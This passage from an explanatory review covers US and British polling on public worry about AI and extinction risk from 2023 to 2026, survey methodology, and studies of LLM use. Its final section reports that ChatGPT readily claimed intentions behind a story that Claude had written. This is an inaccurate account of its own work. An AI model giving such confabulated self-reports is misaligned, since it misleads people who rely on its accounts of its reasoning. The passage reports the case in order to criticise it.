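The most common answer is 1%. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, or 15%. The total is 263, so the mean is 26.3%. If a headline said that Americans put the risk at 26%, it would match nobody's answer on this list, and six of the ten gave lower numbers. A few high answers raise the mean. If the person who answered 80% had said 40%, the mean would fall by four percentage points and the median would not change.

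Elsey and Moss therefore recommended showing the whole distribution, and warned that respondents may not understand what their probabilities imply. A later Rethink Priorities report on Britain cited the most common answer and the median from this result, but not the mean.

Even the median depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the Public First survey, Dupont and colleagues asked about extinction from advanced AI within a hundred years, and about half of those with an opinion put it below 1 in 100. The survey offered six ranges, and 1% was the third-lowest option. People who are unsure may drift toward the middle of the scale, which was around 1% in that survey and 50% in Elsey and Moss's. A similar problem with stated probabilities had come up in Elsey's phobia experiments.

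AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argued that the public's true estimate must be far below 15%, because people consider several other risks bigger. Suppose that someone gives AI 15% and each of the four causes that outranked it in April at least as much. If the five risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends humanity by 2100 is at least

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

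Probably few people believe that. But respondents may give high numbers to every danger a pollster mentions, without adding them up. In that case the 15% would be a poor guide to what they believe, and a lower number wouldn't necessarily be better.

### Measuring the change in worry

Elsey and Moss repeated the question about daily worry in June, when 68% worried only a little or not at all, slightly fewer than in April. They summarized the change using the probability of superiority, which here is the chance that a random person from one month worries more than a random person from the other.

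Suppose that worry is low, middle or high for 20%, 40% and 40% of people in one month, and for 30%, 40% and 30% in another. The person from the first month worries more if they are in the middle and the other person is low, or if they are high and the other is not:

0.40 × 0.30 + 0.40 × (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.40

The two tie if they have the same level of worry:

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.34

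The probability of superiority is 0.40 + ½ × 0.34 = 0.57. If the two months were identical, it would be 0.50.

Rethink Priorities compared worry in its June and April polls and reported a figure of 52%. Its summary called this the chance that a random June respondent would worry more than a random April one, but a footnote explained that ties made this not quite correct. The rounded answers imply that the June respondent would worry more in about 36% of such pairs and less in about 32%, with ties making up the rest. The shift was tiny, and the margin of error included no change. The measure suits ordered answers like these because it doesn't require deciding how much worse "a lot" of worry is than "a fair amount".

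### How firm the opinions were

Both samples were opt-in, so MRP may not have removed all the bias. In April, Elsey and Moss found that where answers differed by internet use, people who used the internet less tended to be more concerned about AI, and concluded that an online sample was unlikely to exaggerate concern. But YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If Prolific has too many users of AI tools, its samples would exaggerate concern. Age may account for part of YouGov's gap, and MRP adjusts for age, but the direction of any remaining bias is unclear.

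AI Impacts listed both polls with a different warning, that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and may decide whether to publish a survey after seeing the results. In June, Elsey and Moss disclosed that they had asked three more questions about AI and were keeping the answers for private analysis. Readers can't tell whether those answers would change their overall impression of public opinion, but withholding them doesn't cast doubt on the published figures.

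A harder problem is that respondents may have had no opinions to report. A pseudo-opinion is an answer that someone with no prior view makes up on the spot. *Fictitious issues revisited* showed that a significant minority of the British public will evaluate policy issues that do not exist, and that people who say they are interested in politics are more likely to do so. In American experiments around 1980, about a third of respondents gave a view on an imaginary Public Affairs Act. The share fell to about one in ten when interviewers first explicitly offered "no opinion" as an option.

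The pause was a real proposal, but it was only a few weeks old, and the question itself told people about it. Only 4% chose "don't know". Elsey and Moss called the April results preliminary for this reason and planned qualitative research into how people understood the questions. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. This consistency makes random answering unlikely, although a general liking for technology could produce both answers on the spot.

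Agreement with a broad statement is also weak evidence of support for a policy. Elsey and Moss warned that people who endorsed the CAIS statement might reject specific measures to implement it, and that people who rejected the comparison with nuclear war might accept some of those measures. Respondents to the June question did not have to consider costs or choose between AI and another priority.

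They concluded from the April results that the public would probably welcome well-designed regulation and efforts to stop companies from racing one another. But they thought there might be "little mass appeal" for more extreme stances, particularly because people expected substantial benefits from AI. They added that campaigns could still change minds, and that they were describing public opinion, not saying what it should be.

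*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, based on a survey about AI, morality and sentience, was more encouraging for campaigners, concluding that strong proposals to reduce risk could be relatively popular. Elsey and Moss did not specify which stances they considered extreme, and support for demanding proposals varied widely. In the Public First survey, 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 49% of voters supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it, nearly the same split Elsey and Moss had found in April for a pause.

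## Tracking public worry about AI from 2024 to 2026

For *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The question didn't mention AI, unlike their 2023 polls of Americans, which named it as a danger. The respondents came from the Prolific panel and answered between July 31 and August 2, 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, sorted the written answers into categories, and a person checked the results. Elsey and Moss then weighted the sample to match British adults on age, education, vote in the 2024 election and several other traits.

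They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but gave people a list of dangers and let them pick up to three.

| Cause of extinction | Named without prompting, 2024 | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
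| AI | 9% | 17% |

The last row does not show that concern about AI halved in a year. Elsey and Moss suggested that a list may remind people of dangers they would not otherwise have thought of, or may reassure those afraid of looking silly that AI is an acceptable answer. They could not choose between the two explanations.

The polls also differed in how many causes people named. About 90% of the British respondents named exactly three, while most of YouGov's appear to have picked two, judging by its percentages. If YouGov's respondents had all picked a third cause in the same pattern as their other choices, each of its figures would be 50% higher. Climate change would rise from 38% to 57%, almost the same as in the open question, and AI would rise to about 26%, nearly three times the unprompted figure. So prompting seems to matter much more for AI than for climate change. The categories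 also affect the results, since 75% of people named either weapons of mass destruction or war in general.

The limit of three answers also complicates comparisons between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. Elsey and Moss suspected that these voters had room to name AI because they were less likely to name climate change. Nor does the question measure how likely people thought any of their answers were.

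### The design of Pulse

RP had considered putting the open question in Pulse, but written answers take respondents too long and would have cost too much, so Pulse uses fixed questions that RP can repeat. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the 2024 wave, describes a sample from CloudResearch, a company that recruits from several online panels. Quotas kept the sample close to the population on age, income, party and other traits, and RP then applied MRP. Of the 8,034 people who began the survey, 4,890 remained after RP removed suspected bots, duplicates, inattentive respondents and people who repeatedly claimed to know invented things. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work connected with effective altruism, supported the project.

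RP had wanted to run Pulse every month to see how opinion responded to events such as the release of a new model. Moss said in the comments on *Pulse 2024* that a change in funding had led RP to plan quarterly surveys instead. In practice, the first two waves were about seven months apart. Moss also said that the surveys had not examined why worry was rising.

Elsey analyzed the AI results of the second wave in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025). The question about daily worry was the same one he had used in 2023.

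| How much people worry about AI's effects | April 2023 | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | about 8% | 14% | about 15% |

The probability of superiority for 2025 was .59 against April 2023 and .57 against June 2023, but only .51 against 2024, with an interval from .50 to .52. Rethink Priorities took the first two figures to mean that 57–59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. That is a misreading, because the measure compares different people and many pairs tie. The rounded answers imply that if random people from 2025 and April 2023 were paired, the person from 2025 would be more worried in about 45% of pairs, less worried in 27%, and equally worried in 28%.

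The rise since 2023 also coincides with a change of panel, from Prolific to CloudResearch. MRP may not have removed every difference between the two panels, so some of the increase may be due to differences in who answered.

Women, Democrats and people with lower incomes tended to worry more. The results for race are unclear because the report's summary lists white adults among the more worried groups, while the main text says non-white adults worried more. The summary is probably wrong. The main text also describes Asian Americans' greater worry compared with white adults as surprising, because Asian Americans were relatively favorable to faster AI development.

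### Present harms and catastrophic ones

Some campaigners who worry about human extinction and some who worry about biased algorithms have dismissed each other's causes. Elsey used Pulse to examine whether the public is divided in the same way. In the second wave, 2,818 people rated statements about AI from −3 to +3. "AI poses significant danger" described a threat to humanity that called for research, regulation or even a pause, while "AI acceleration" favored developing AI faster to gain its benefits. Half the respondents also saw "Ethics", which expressed concern about bias and privacy, and the other half saw "Ethics over speculation", which put those problems ahead of more speculative dangers.

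Average agreement was 1.4 for "Ethics", 1.2 for "AI poses significant danger", 1.0 for "Ethics over speculation" and −0.3 for "AI acceleration". People who agreed that AI was a significant danger also tended to agree with "Ethics over speculation", even though the latter seems to dismiss such dangers (the correlation was .49 in the first wave). Removing the comparison with speculative dangers raised agreement with the ethics statement and strengthened its correlation with the danger statement. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public is concerned about both kinds of harm.

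A habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster says is unlikely to explain the positive correlation between the danger and ethics statements. That habit would also have made both correlate positively with "AI acceleration", but the correlations were negative (−.34 for danger and −.18 for ethics in the first wave). A general dislike of AI would explain the whole pattern, though, even if respondents had not thought much about either kind of harm. The results are good evidence that most people do not see the two concerns as rivals, but weaker evidence that people give them equal weight, since respondents on average also agreed with putting present harms first.

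In the first wave, AI risk ranked in the bottom half of ten causes rated for importance, well behind cancer research and mental health. But Democrats and Republicans rated it about equally, whereas their average ratings for climate change were 8.7 and 5.8. Rethink Priorities saw this as an opportunity for safety proposals that both parties could support.

### Whether worry has leveled off

Worry had hardly changed between the two waves, so Elsey suggested it might be stabilizing as people got used to AI. He expected a third wave later in 2025 to test this better, and thought a major event involving AI could still change opinion. Rethink Priorities listed the second wave among its 2025 work, but no results from a third seem to have appeared.

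The evidence for a plateau was weak from the start. Over the roughly 14 months between June 2023 and the first wave of Pulse, the probability of superiority reached .56. At the same pace, it would have been about .53 over the seven months between the two waves, and Elsey found .51. That is a small slowdown, and the change of panel may have exaggerated the earlier rise.

None of the main 2026 polls repeats Elsey's question. The closest is a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, in which half said they were worried about AI. In Pulse, about 44% had worried at least a fair amount in early 2025, but people can call themselves worried about AI without worrying in daily life, so the six-point difference means little. Rutgers' figures for anger are more useful because they come from repeated surveys. The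 share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in 2026. Worry may have leveled off, but with anger rising, that would hardly mean people were becoming comfortable with AI.

Elsey attributed a plateau in worry to AI becoming normal. If familiarity reduced worry, daily users should be much less worried than everyone else. But the difference was small, and 48% of daily users in a Rutgers survey said they were worried. People who like AI are presumably also more likely to use it daily, which makes the small difference even more surprising.

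Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found a similar mix of use and unease in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, and 31% expected equal amounts of both. Adults under 30 were more negative than older adults, whereas in Pulse, people over 65 had been among the most likely to agree with the statements about risk. The two surveys asked different questions, so the age pattern may not have reversed, but the Pew result is a reason not to assume that opposition to AI will fade as younger people replace older ones.

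Extinction remains a separate matter from everyday worry. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. That leaves about 2% who did both:

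27% − 25% = 2%

By the same arithmetic, about two-thirds of the 6% who ranked AI as a top issue did not think extinction was likely. Rounding makes these small percentages imprecise, but most voters who prioritize AI seem to have other reasons. Jain and his colleagues argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives.

Elsey and Moss's 2023 estimates were 9% for extinction within 10 years and 22% within 50. The 27% is not clear evidence of a rise since then, because Jain's summary gives no time limit and his respondents were registered voters, not all adults.

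Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The 63% is higher than the 51% who had supported a pause in 2023, but people can think AI is advancing too quickly without wanting to stop it. Jain reported that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing.

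In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Support for strict regulation was 62% among Democrats and 57% among Republicans, similar to the small party difference in Pulse's results on AI risk. Between 2024 and 2026, trust in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

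### Who uses language models

Elsey also worked on a three-part project about the use of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. *LLM use in the workplace* (Elsey, Sleegers and Moss, 2025) drew on interviews with 19 enthusiastic users between April and July 2024. Elsey and Willem Sleegers wrote it, and Moss managed the work. One interviewee had built a system for an insurance company that transcribed customers' calls and showed staff the relevant parts of the policy while the customer was still talking. Another had moved into a cybersecurity job and relied almost entirely on a chatbot to suggest security checks and validate them. Some interviewees got no useful help in at least half their attempts, but said they quickly noticed when this happened. Rethink Priorities found that almost none had a systematic way of checking for errors.

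The interviews helped the team design two surveys. Elsey analyzed the data and wrote the report for Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*, which was based on the team's November 2024 survey of 1,370 adults. An estimated 47% had used an LLM, and 40% had used ChatGPT. In a typical week, 56% did not use an LLM and another 15% used one for less than an hour.

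These estimates were probably somewhat high, as a comparison with other polls suggests.

| Survey | ChatGPT | Any chatbot or major AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2024 | 23% | |
| Pew, August 2024 | | 33% |
| Rethink Priorities, November 2024 | 40% | 47% |
| Rutgers, November 2024 | | 50% |
| Pew, February–March 2025 | 34% | |
| Pew, February 2026 | 44% | 49% |
| Rutgers, July 2026 | | 72% |

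Pew found fewer ChatGPT users in early 2025 than Elsey had estimated three months earlier, although use was growing. RP and Rutgers both used opt-in online samples, while Pew also interviewed some people by telephone. The large gap between Pew and Rutgers in 2026 is partly due to wording, because Pew asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot and Rutgers counted anyone who had used at least one major AI tool.

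Rethink Priorities acknowledged that its panels might attract people who like technology. It had balanced the sample on social media use because too many Reddit users had badly skewed an earlier sample. It also used the same method to estimate presidential approval and came close to the average of other polls. That result is a useful check on political bias, but not much help in detecting whether a panel has too many people who try new software. A simpler weighting of the same answers put ChatGPT use at 36%, closer to Pew's figure. Rethink Priorities generally considers MRP more accurate, but the simpler method may have done better here. Having too many AI users may not distort the worry estimates much if daily users worry about as much as everyone else, as they did in the 2026 Rutgers survey.

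For the third part, Rethink Priorities' *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers*, Sleegers and Elsey surveyed 1,963 people with programming or other technical skills between January and March 2025 and found that 91% had used an LLM for work. The sample was not random, and they lacked the information on the makeup of the US tech workforce needed to weight it, so the results may not hold for tech workers in general.

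In both surveys, some users compared their productivity with the time before they had LLMs, and others imagined losing them. Tech workers in the first group reported being 1.22 times as productive, on average. Losing the tools should then reduce output to about 1/1.22, or 82% of its current level, but the second group expected 88%. Members of the general public reported being only 1.03 times as productive but expected to fall to 93% without LLMs, a larger drop than that gain implies. People may have changed how they work since adopting the tools, so the two answers need not match, but the estimated benefit still depends on which question people get. Rethink Priorities warned that these were only perceptions, and cited a study in which experienced developers thought LLMs had sped them up while timing suggested a slight slowdown.

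### What a chatbot can report about itself

Elsey has also questioned how much a chatbot's reports about itself reveal. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another user argued that the leading chatbots had a sense of purpose, and invited doubters to ask one what it had intended by something it said. Elsey, who posts as Jamie E, replied that a chatbot would certainly give a sensible answer but might only be producing text that fitted the conversation.

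To demonstrate this, he asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a relaxing children's bedtime story. He then gave ChatGPT a document containing his request, the story, and a question about what "your" intention had been in setting the opening in a small garden at night. ChatGPT readily explained why it had chosen the garden. It had not written the story, so it could not have been reporting an intention behind it.

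Elsey responded to the objection that people also invent reasons for their actions by saying that this was beside the point. The other user had offered the chatbot's explanation as direct evidence of purpose, but a chatbot could produce an equally convincing explanation where no such purpose existed, so the explanation could not show whether there was one. The argument is sound, and one example is enough to support it. It does not show that Claude had no intention when it wrote the story, or that chatbots can never report on themselves accurately.

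Testing that requires comparing the reports with something else. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their choices of conversation topics and their behavior in a virtual environment, including when choices carried costs or rewards. Statements and behavior were reliably correlated, so the reports contained some information about what the models would do, unlike ChatGPT's account of the garden. But training could have shaped both the statements and the choices without the model examining itself, and a stable preference for a topic is easier to check than the reason for a single past decision.
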